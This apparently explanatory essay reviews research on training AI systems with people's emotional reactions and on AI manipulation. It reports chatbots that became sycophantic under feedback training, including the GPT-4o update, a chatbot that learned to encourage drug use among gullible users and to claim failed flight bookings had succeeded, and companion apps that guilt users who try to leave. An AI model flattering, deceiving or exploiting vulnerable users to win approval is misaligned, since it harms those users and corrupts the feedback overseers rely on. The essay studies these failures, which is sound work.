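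The tutor could also ask her. If her answer is right 90% of the time, it provides as much evidence as about 89 independent observations of her face. As long as politeness doesn't affect the answer too, one reply in favour of hints would raise a system's confidence to 97% if it had been stuck at 80%. The tutor can also ask about the exam in June, while her face mostly reflects how the last few minutes went.

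## Training AI systems on people's emotional reactions

To learn from people's reactions, an AI system has to turn a smile, a laugh or a sharp reply into a number and then change its behaviour to raise that number. Researchers have tried this with a drawing program, a simulated taxi, a video game character and several chatbots. The reactions often contained some usable information, but the chatbot experiments also showed that a system can get more positive reactions without its users thinking it is any better.

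### Sketches, a taxi and Super Mario

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the first successes. The researchers recorded people's faces as they looked at drawings by Sketch RNN, a neural network trained on a large collection of human sketches. In a pilot with seven people, they checked which expressions went with approval. People who rated a sketch highly tended to look more amused and contented, and less sad or concentrated, according to facial expression software, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in size. The researchers then collected reactions from 28 people to 334 sketches of things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses, and compared each expression with that person's average.

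Sketch RNN draws each picture from a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained one network to predict viewers' expressions from the list, and a second to adjust the list to make the predicted expressions more positive. After this training, the program drew cats with larger, smiling faces, and fewer of its rhinoceroses looked like scribbles.

New viewers, who did not know which version had made each sketch, looked more amused and less sad when they saw the adjusted version's drawings. In a separate test, people chose between two sketches and preferred the adjusted version in 2,843 of 4,613 choices (about 62%). This test is more convincing because it asked people what they liked instead of measuring their smiles again. But the experiment compared the new version only with the original Sketch RNN, so we cannot know from it whether training on facial expressions improved the program more than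 training on ordinary ratings would have. The expressions were also a noisy signal, since viewers smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces on the screen, and looked sadder the more sketches they had already seen.

In Cui and colleagues' taxi experiment, participants' pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers trained a network to predict from participants' face and head movements whether the taxi had just picked up a passenger, hit a roadblock or hit a parked car. Ten new participants then watched a taxi that used their reactions to update its estimates of each object's value. In nine of the ten sessions, it earned more than a taxi following a random policy. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking of the objects that led to the best possible driving.

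The researchers also adapted the network to a different task, in which 14 of the original participants watched a robot sort rubbish for recycling. Pooling all the viewers' reactions produced a ranking of eight recorded attempts that had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking. Both results are real but modest. A random policy is easy to beat, the taxi task involved ranking only three kinds of object, and pooling viewers removes much of the variation that makes one person's face hard to interpret.

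*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in a version of Super Mario. The researchers used a method called TAMER, in which a person presses keys to reward or punish the character's actions, and the character learns to predict and seek those rewards. People in TAMER studies press the keys a lot at first and then lose interest, so the researchers wondered whether facial expressions could replace the key presses. They told some visitors that their expressions would also train the character, although only the key presses did, and showed some a leaderboard comparing them with the friends and relatives playing beside them.

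Afterwards the researchers trained a network to tell from two seconds of video whether a visitor had pressed the reward key or the punishment key. It was right 66% of the time for visitors who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard and 78% of the time for those who had both, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers then replayed the training sessions, replacing each keypress with the network's prediction. In three of the four groups, Mario learned only a little better than from random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, he reached a score of about 10. Li and colleagues describe this as close to the score of about 20 that perfect predictions would have given.

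So faces worked best when people used them on purpose. A visitor who knows that Mario is watching and makes a big frown is giving deliberate feedback, much as she would by pressing a key. The replay was also easier than real use would be, because the network only had to interpret faces at moments when the visitor had pressed a key. In real use, it would also have to distinguish a smile about Mario from a smile about something her brother had said.

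### People who saw a robot's mistake but did not show it

Most people who talk to a robot have not been told to be expressive. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 40 people who each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. The researchers scripted four kinds of mistake, such as interrupting the person or making an irrelevant comment. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether they thought the robot had said something wrong or inappropriate. They marked about 27% of the 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

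This design is unusually good because earlier studies relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every mistake the researchers planted. The software did worse under it. The best model had an AUC of 0.48, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random exchange with a mistake than to a random one without. Random guessing would score 0.5.

To check whether the model's design was the problem, the researchers trained and tested it again on short clips from a website of animated images, in which people looked either neutral or obviously confused. Its accuracy was only about 70%, which a program could match by labeling every clip "confused", but its AUC rose to 0.78, which shows that it had learned something about confused faces.

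The researchers then showed 17 people silent video clips of 20 single exchanges with the robot. On average they classified 56% of the clips correctly, and they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The best of them got 70%, the same score as answering "no mistake" every time, since 14 of the 20 clips contained no mistake.

Twenty silent clips is a small sample, and people with access to the words would probably have done much better. The button may also have given participants less reason to show irritation, and the robot never responded to their faces. Still, the participants knew that the robot had made a mistake and their faces often did not show it, a problem that better cameras would not solve. A robot that treated an untroubled face as approval would have learned that its interruptions were acceptable.

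### Chatbots that learned to be cheerful

Written conversation offers other signals, such as laughter and friendly words. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues put a varied set of chatbots online and collected about 45,000 exchanges with users. Software estimated how positive each user's reply was and checked it for laughter. Users could also vote a response up or down. The researchers compared 30 possible rewards with these votes and kept the ones that matched, including the user's sentiment and laughter and some of the chatbot's own behaviours, such as asking questions.

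They trained new versions on the stored conversations, and 80 people recruited online then chatted with these versions and rated them. The table compares several versions with the original chatbot, which had learned only from existing dialogue. Positive reactions are on a standardised scale where 0 is average, quality is rated from 1 to 7, and the total is the sum of five such ratings, including fluency and empathy.

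| Version | Positive reactions from users | Quality | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | −0.04 | 2.65 | 16.0 |
| Trained on the reward alone | 0.01 | 1.30 | 8.7 |
| Same, with cautious estimates | −0.12 | 1.53 | 9.4 |
| Trained to stay close to the original, first method | 0.10 | 2.23 | 12.2 |
| Trained to stay close to the original, second method | 0.25 | 1.98 | 11.3 |

The version that got the most positive reactions from users had a lower quality rating than the chatbot it started from. Users found all the trained versions much more repetitive. The researchers think the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the data.

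Emotional signals don't explain all of this, because the combined reward also included the chatbot's own behaviour. When the researchers rewarded only the user's positive sentiment, quality was 2.60, about the same as for the original, and the total was 14.4. Rewarding only upvotes gave similar results. The best total, 15.5, came from rewarding the chatbot for not repeating itself, which doesn't involve anyone's emotions. None of these versions clearly beat the original, and the margins of error are wide enough that they may not differ from it or from one another.

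In an earlier paper from the project, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), the chatbot trained on the reward alone asked a long question every time, including "where did you say to me?", because questions and long sentences earned points. The versions that stayed closer to ordinary language became polite, supportive and cheerful. When a user said only hello, one of them replied that it was happy the user was not alone. The user answered that this was very nice, and that answer counted as a success.

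### How training finds the errors in a reward

These experiments contain two kinds of error, and they have different effects. Suppose that software reads each reaction as approval or disapproval, and is right with probability a. If its mistakes are random, they weaken the signal without changing its direction. The system can still learn the same lesson, but it needs more reactions:

reactions needed ≈ reactions needed with perfect reading / (2a − 1)²

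A system would need about ten times as many reactions at the 66% accuracy that Li and colleagues got from ordinary museum visitors, and about three times as many at 78%. A product with millions of users might easily collect that many.

Systematic errors depend on what the system does. Averaged over many people, the reward for a behaviour b is then:

average reward for b = how satisfied people are with b + the systematic error for b

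More data makes this average more precise but does not remove the second term. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who had time to think would rate a frank comment on their business plan at 7 and a flattering one at 5. In the moment, frankness stings, which lowers its rating by one point, while flattery pleases, which raises its rating by two. The system is trained on a 6 for frankness and a 7 for flattery, so it learns to flatter. For the same reason, it would learn not to mention that the plan needs a licence the user cannot get.

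Checking the signal before training may not reveal the problem. If only one answer in fifty is flattering, reactions could still correlate well with satisfaction across the whole set. Training then rewards the flattering answers and makes them more common. Once most answers are flattering, the old correlation no longer describes the system's behaviour. This is less of a problem when reactions are used only to measure satisfaction, because measuring does not normally produce more of the cases where the measurement is wrong.

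Even random errors can mislead a system that learns from a fixed set of old conversations. It has to estimate how users would react to replies that nobody has tried. Some of these estimates will be too high by chance, and a system that always picks the reply with the highest estimate will tend to pick those replies. This is probably part of why the chatbot trained on the reward alone started talking nonsense.

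### RLVER and the feelings of a simulated user

Real reactions are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers now use a language model to play the user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used this method to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort people. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply, the model playing the user reasons about how that character would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

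On a test with 100 new scenarios, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from training the model to write out its thoughts before each reply, since a version trained without this step reached only 61.7.

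The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, played by default by the same model, DeepSeek-V3. The score therefore shows that Qwen2.5-7B became much better at pleasing DeepSeek-V3's characters. Some of that skill may well transfer to people, because the model has to infer what a character wants without being told. But the rewards are "verifiable" in a weaker sense than in mathematics, where a checker can confirm that the answer to an equation is right. Someone can check that the reasoning behind a score is consistent with the character's description, but there is no person whose feelings could show the score to be wrong.

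The evidence that the simulator is realistic has the same limitation. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that its emotion scores correlate at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that counsellors use to assess how well a client feels understood. These ratings came from DeepSeek-V3, not from real clients. The model played the simulated users and then rated the thoughts it had produced for them. The high correlation shows that the characters' thoughts and scores are consistent with each other, but it would be just as high if neither resembled a real person's feelings.

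What the characters want also affects which responses are rewarded. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 involve someone who believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree, and another 57 involve someone who wants sincere praise. So in about a quarter of the conversations, the model is supposed to agree or give praise regardless of what happened. About as many characters want help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of the problem, so the reward does not always favour flattery. Still, praise became much more common during training, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but the model could also have learned to do whatever raises the score, and the score cannot be used to tell which happened.

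The researchers also tried a stricter simulator, whose characters revealed less about their feelings and responded well only if the model addressed their underlying goal. Models trained with it did worse, even when tested on equally demanding characters (44.7, against 59.6 for the model trained with the easier ones). Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. The skill of the model trained with easier characters partly carried over to stricter ones, which is some evidence that it hadn't only learned to exploit lenient characters. A better test would have real people talk to both versions and say how they felt afterwards, and perhaps again a week later.

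### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI in effect ran a much larger experiment by accident. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

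The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, so software doesn't have to infer its meaning as it would with a smile. But people usually give it before they know whether the advice was any good, and OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

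Training can favor agreeable answers even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose, as some invented figures show. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while an agreeable answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the agreeable answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Neither signal has changed, and each might look useful when tested separately.

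Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The training and the user trial both used thumbs-up ratings, so if people give flattery a thumbs-up, training will encourage it and a flattering model will also score well in the trial.

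OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so the episode does not prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem. It does show that replacing facial expressions with explicit ratings would not by itself prevent this kind of failure. Training on users' facial expressions as they read the model's compliments would probably have rewarded flattery even more.

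### Remedies

Developers can limit how far training moves a system from its starting point. In their chatbot experiments, Jaques and colleagues used a version of this objective:

objective = average reward / c − distance from the original model

The distance measures how different the trained chatbot's choice of words is from the original's, and a larger c makes the reward count for less. This penalty is the best tested of the remedies. With it, total ratings rose from 8.7 to between 11 and 12 and the nonsense mostly disappeared, but ratings remained below the original's 16.0. The penalty prevents bizarre ways of earning the reward, but it may not prevent cheerful flattery, which is ordinary language and can stay fairly close to the original chatbot's.

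The same researchers tried to make the chatbot avoid replies it knew little about. They had it make several slightly different estimates of how well a reply would do and rely on the lowest. This alone raised the total rating only from 8.7 to 9.4, well within the margin of error. The method helps when the estimates differ. If they all rest on the assumption that a pleased user is a satisfied one, they will be similar for flattering replies, and using the lowest will make little difference.

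Explicit judgements can help correct for misleading reactions if developers keep the two separate. In the sketching experiment, ratings determined which expressions to reward, and people's choices between sketches then tested the result. This is good practice, but the experiment had no version without the ratings, so nobody knows how much they contributed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before each release and block a launch over poor behaviour even if users in trials liked the model. Such tests work best if developers do not also train on them, because training would then reward the model for exploiting the tests' errors too.

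An AI system could use emotion more modestly, as a reason to ask a question. When the algebra student frowns, the tutor could ask whether the hint was confusing, and learn only from her answer. If it has misread the frown, it has only asked one unnecessary question. Janssens and colleagues similarly suggest designing conversations so that the robot asks for feedback where it needs it, but they did not test this. Their results also show that a robot using their software to choose a quarter of its remarks to ask about would find about a quarter of its mistakes, the same as if it had chosen at random. People who hide their annoyance would rarely be asked, so a sensible design would put some of its questions to people who look happy.

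Delayed ratings address flattery most directly, because they give people time to find out whether an answer helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was revising its methods to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not report results. However, fewer people will give delayed ratings, and even the immediate votes in the chatbot study were too rare to train on effectively. A user who is asked after a month cannot easily say which of a hundred answers helped. Memory also distorts judgments, as it did for the people who chose the longer trial in cold water. The exam in June provides a check on the tutor's methods, but a person whom a chatbot persuaded to leave a job may need years to decide whether the advice was good.

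## Whether manipulation depends on reading emotions correctly

Critics of emotion recognition tend to say both that it does not work and that companies will use it to manipulate people. These claims are in tension, because software that cannot tell an anxious customer from a calm one should be of little use to a seller who wants to exploit anxiety. If the software can tell them apart, the danger is real, but the scientific objections are much weaker.

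A system can learn by trial and error which messages change people's behaviour, without identifying anyone's emotions. A machine's account of someone's feelings may also influence her if she believes it, even if it is only a guess. Both cases count against the dilemma's premise that a manipulator has to know what the target feels.

### What counts as manipulation

Definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be explained as planning towards an objective, whether or not it has a mind. Its influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without that influence.

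A system can influence people without manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. The software is useful only if it changes what students believe, and a student can consent to that.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Some define it as intentional and covert influence, while others require only that the manipulator wants a result and is reckless about how to get it. Carroll and colleagues see problems both with requiring intent and with dropping the requirement. A definition that requires intent may be impossible to apply to software, because there is no agreed test for intent in software. Without the requirement, a system that produced one manipulative sentence while trying out random replies would count as a manipulator. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing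 intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The last option suits systems trained on people's reactions. OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter users, but since that episode any developer who trains on thumbs-up ratings can foresee that their model might flatter users too.

Researchers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective the user does not know about, and Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample. A person can see that someone is trying to make her feel guilty and still give in. If manipulation requires neither intent nor concealment, both guilt trips and unintentional flattery count as manipulation.

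### Tailoring a message to the person

The large experiments closest to emotional targeting gave AI systems facts about people other than their emotions and measured whether this made the systems more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

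Compared with debates between two people without this information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with the information. The researchers convert this into a more intuitive figure:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

When personalised GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time.

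But this compares an AI that has personal information with a human who has none. To isolate the value of the information, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a statistically significant advantage for the personalised version, but Salvi and colleagues later found a calculation error, which they corrected in September 2026 in *Author Correction*. The corrected odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, with a margin of error from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

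Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the benefit of personalisation much more precisely. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method they tried added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29.

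The two experiments are consistent, because the wide range in the corrected result includes effects close to zero. For politics, the larger study is the better guide. Personalisation may matter more outside politics, or when it uses different information. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite a study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. They suggest that researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by personalisation.

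Neither Salvi's nor Hackenburg's team tested emotion reading. Both teams gave their models facts that participants had supplied about themselves, and Hackenburg's team also included participants' opinions. An emotion detector would supply a guess, often a poor one, about a state that might last only a few minutes. But knowing that someone is frightened right now might help a persuader more than knowing her age.

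Direct tests are rare and small. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), a small humanoid robot called NAO talked with people about their study habits, caffeine and sleep. It had eight versions of each question and chose one according to the emotion it had last recognised in the person. The researchers asked participants whether they intended to change their habits, then offered them a drink to see whether their behaviour matched. This is the right kind of outcome to measure, but the experimental group had only 27 people and the control group 15. A study of that size is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, far larger than we would expect from the personalisation experiments.

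A more convincing experiment would match some messages to the emotion the software detected, some to an emotion picked at random and some to the emotion people said they felt. If the randomly matched messages were as persuasive as those matched to the detected emotion, the effect would come from the messages' emotional tone rather than from the detection.

### What a weak signal is worth to a seller

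Even a poor emotion detector can be profitable for a company that contacts enough people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer can send either a calm advertisement or an urgent one about everything that might go wrong. One person in five is anxious. The calm advertisement sells a policy to 1% of everyone, while the urgent one sells to 3% of anxious people but only 0.5% of others. The insurer buys a detector that flags 40% of anxious people and 25% of the rest, and sends the urgent advertisement to everyone it flags.

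| Policy, per million people | Sales to anxious people | Sales to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm message to everyone | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Urgent message to everyone | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Urgent message to those the weak detector flags | 3,600 | 7,000 | 10,600 |
| Urgent message to those a perfect detector flags | 6,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |

The weak detector flags 280,000 people, but only 80,000 of them are anxious, so it is wrong about 71% of the people it flags. It still brings in 600 extra sales per million people, and sales to anxious people rise by 80%. The errors reduce the insurer's gain only slightly, but they expose 200,000 people who were not anxious to a message designed to frighten them.

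A weak signal is not always profitable, however. If the urgent message persuaded 2% of anxious people to buy instead of 3%, it would be worth sending only to groups in which more than a third were anxious. Only 29% of the flagged group are anxious, so the insurer would do better to ignore the detector and send everyone the calm message. A signal has commercial value only if it is strong enough to change which message works best for the people it picks out. The reassuring half of the dilemma is therefore sometimes right, depending on the messages and prices as well as the detector's accuracy.

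### Learning what works by trial and error

A persuader can learn which messages work by testing many of them, without knowing what anyone feels. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. Another model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, about five times the average gain from personalisation. The persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of a much larger commercial model.

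The gain was smaller for leading commercial models, at 0.63 points. The method made the open models produce more factual claims, and it did not seem to find a hidden way to exploit emotions. Across the experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People who change their minds because of many confident claims, some of them false, have arguably been manipulated, even though the model did not need to read their emotions.

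*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and others, 2024) studied a chatbot that learns from approval instead of changes of opinion. Language models played users who wanted things such as a flight booking, advice on whether to try smoking, or support with an addiction. They talked to the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and gave it positive or negative feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

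When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged people to use drugs, and it said that bookings had gone through when the booking software had returned an error. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic, so that only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. Those users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice, since treating all users the same way would have lost it one group's approval.

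The result held even when the two groups differed in some way other than their described gullibility, because training can use any clue that correlates with the reward. Trial and error therefore avoids the dilemma. A developer who wants to know whether someone is lonely needs a valid measure of loneliness, but a system trained to get approval only needs something that predicts approval. It may use a real sign of loneliness, a turn of phrase or the time of day, without anyone having to identify which.

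Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, because the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In flight booking, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

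No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The susceptible users were easy to identify because each conversation began with a description of the user, whereas real people reveal their weaknesses less clearly. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training will lead a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if the clues are there, but they don't show how many such people use chatbots or how clear the clues would be.

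### Saying goodbye to a companion app

People who use companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, often say goodbye before leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how the apps reply. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, neediness or the promise of something interesting.

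The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, had none. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behaviour. That may be right, but the audit included only one wellness app. It also cannot show whether anyone designed the replies to keep users talking. A model might have learned them from users' reactions or copied them from romantic fiction.

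The researchers tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six fixed lines, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint of something left to say | 3.60 | 98 |
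| Grabbing the user's arm (described in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative line kept people longer than the neutral one, and none required Jessie to infer an emotion. Each line was the same for everyone who received it. An app only has to recognise the farewell, and De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in real conversations using a list of 60 common expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl".

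Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five lines, but enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. Among a sample of people who replied, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who answered "You have been more than enough" after Jessie begged them to stay.

An app that counted messages would record angry replies as successes. One that also measured anger accurately could leave angry people alone, but only if its developers rewarded it for doing so. A system rewarded only for messages might learn to annoy people to get more replies.

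The participants were paid and had just met Jessie, and even the most effective line kept them less than 90 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore such lines. Companies have a commercial reason for restraint, because in a further experiment manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

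### How well manipulation works on average

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published one of the largest tests of manipulation by a recent model. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics with some participants and to avoid deception with others. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The petitions, charities and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

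In the policy conversations, Gemini used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. But the two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions and getting people to act, and both generally did better than the cards. The instructions affected some outcomes in the other two areas. In the supplement conversations, Gemini without the instructions was less successful than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

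Appeals to fear and guilt, which most directly target emotion, were associated with less change of opinion, while speaking ill of other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may also have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. Still, an experiment in *The critical role of emotional communication for motivated reasoning* found no significant difference between emotional and rational appeals in how much people thought their attitudes had changed.

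Sceptics can reasonably argue that such effects are modest. The conversations with GPT-4o in Hackenburg's first study moved opinions by about 10 points out of 100, and roughly 4 points remained a month later. Participants were also paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas in ordinary life they could end the conversation.

Facebook's best-known experiment on emotion produced a much smaller effect. For one week in January 2012, researchers reduced the number of posts with positive or negative words in the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them. The results, published in 2014, showed that users who saw fewer positive posts wrote roughly one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if you picked at random one user whose feed had changed and one whose feed had not, the first would have written fewer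 positive words about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Carroll and colleagues cite the study as evidence that changes to a feed can affect people's moods, but it measured only the words people wrote.

A small average effect can still be a concern, for two reasons. First, a company with a billion users can profit from an effect too small for any of them to notice. Second, an average can hide large effects on a few people. Personalisation's average effect of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43 points, or that 98% of people did not move and the other 2% moved by more than 21. A system like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would probably produce the second pattern, which an evaluation that reports only averages would not reveal.

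### Believing what a machine says about one's feelings

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about events that had recently affected them emotionally, and told them that a mood meter used an algorithm to assess how positive or negative their writing was. The meter's needle actually moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters. The median rating for its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

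Some participants tested the meter with words such as "trust", saw the needle go up and concluded it worked. Others made excuses for it. One person thought they had given it too little to work with, and a few wrote as if it could detect how they really felt, beyond what their words expressed. This was a tiny pilot study, and the researchers were still adjusting the design during the first four sessions.

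*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a larger experiment with 64 people. A sensor measured sweat on their skin, which increases with both excitement and stress. The researchers told some participants that the readings showed they were "alert and engaged", told others that the readings showed stress, and gave the rest no interpretation. These descriptions significantly influenced what participants said they felt. Some people overrode their own judgement because they believed the system could detect emotions that they could not.

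This creates a trap for anyone who tests emotion recognition by asking users whether it was right. Suppose a meter is completely random, but people who have seen it give it 30% of the weight when they report their mood and give their own feeling the other 70%. If the two vary equally, the correlation between the meter and their reports would be:

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.39

That is slightly higher than the 0.37 Koch and colleagues achieved when predicting contentment from recorded speech. A random device could therefore appear to beat one of the better emotion models just because people saw its reading first. Researchers can avoid this by asking people how they feel before showing them the reading.

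The same problem makes *In Sync* hard to interpret. In that experiment, people who saw their heart rate while working on short tasks reported stress levels that matched it more closely, although they were no more or less stressed than others. The display may have helped them notice their bodies, or they may have copied their answers from it.

A chatbot can also influence what people report without showing them any reading of their emotions. In *Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (2019), a chatbot asked people about their mood several times a day and gave emotionally suitable replies. They reported good moods more often, but weekly questionnaires showed no improvement in how they felt. One participant found the replies to negative moods disheartening and became reluctant to report such moods, which a system trained on the mood reports would have counted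 as success.

People do not always defer to machines about how they feel. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), several participants noticed that a dashboard had misjudged their emotions, and people disregarded it. The software looked for emotional words, so it labelled anyone who discussed a sad subject as sad. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that smartwatch users trusted themselves when they were certain how they felt, though a reading worse than they expected sometimes worried them. An exerciser interviewed for *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You* used to check his recovery score first thing in the morning. A low score immediately made him feel bad, and a high one lifted his mood.

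A wellness app could exploit this by telling users that they are stressed and then offering a paid breathing course. If users believed the reading, a false one would sell the course as well as a true one. But these studies mostly measured what people said about themselves, and none measured whether a false reading made them buy anything. So there is stronger evidence that machines can influence how people describe their feelings than that anyone can use this influence to control what people do.

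### Detecting distress in order to help

Emotion readings can also help people control their own behaviour. *Theoretically-Based Emotion Regulation Strategies Using a Mobile App and Wearable Sensor* describes a trial with homeless adolescent mothers who wore a band that measured sweating. When the signal rose, the system sent a message to their phones. Because of technical faults, fewer mothers received alerts than planned, but many who did said the messages made them stop and pay attention to what they were doing. One mother got an alert just as she was losing her temper in an argument, and paused to read it.

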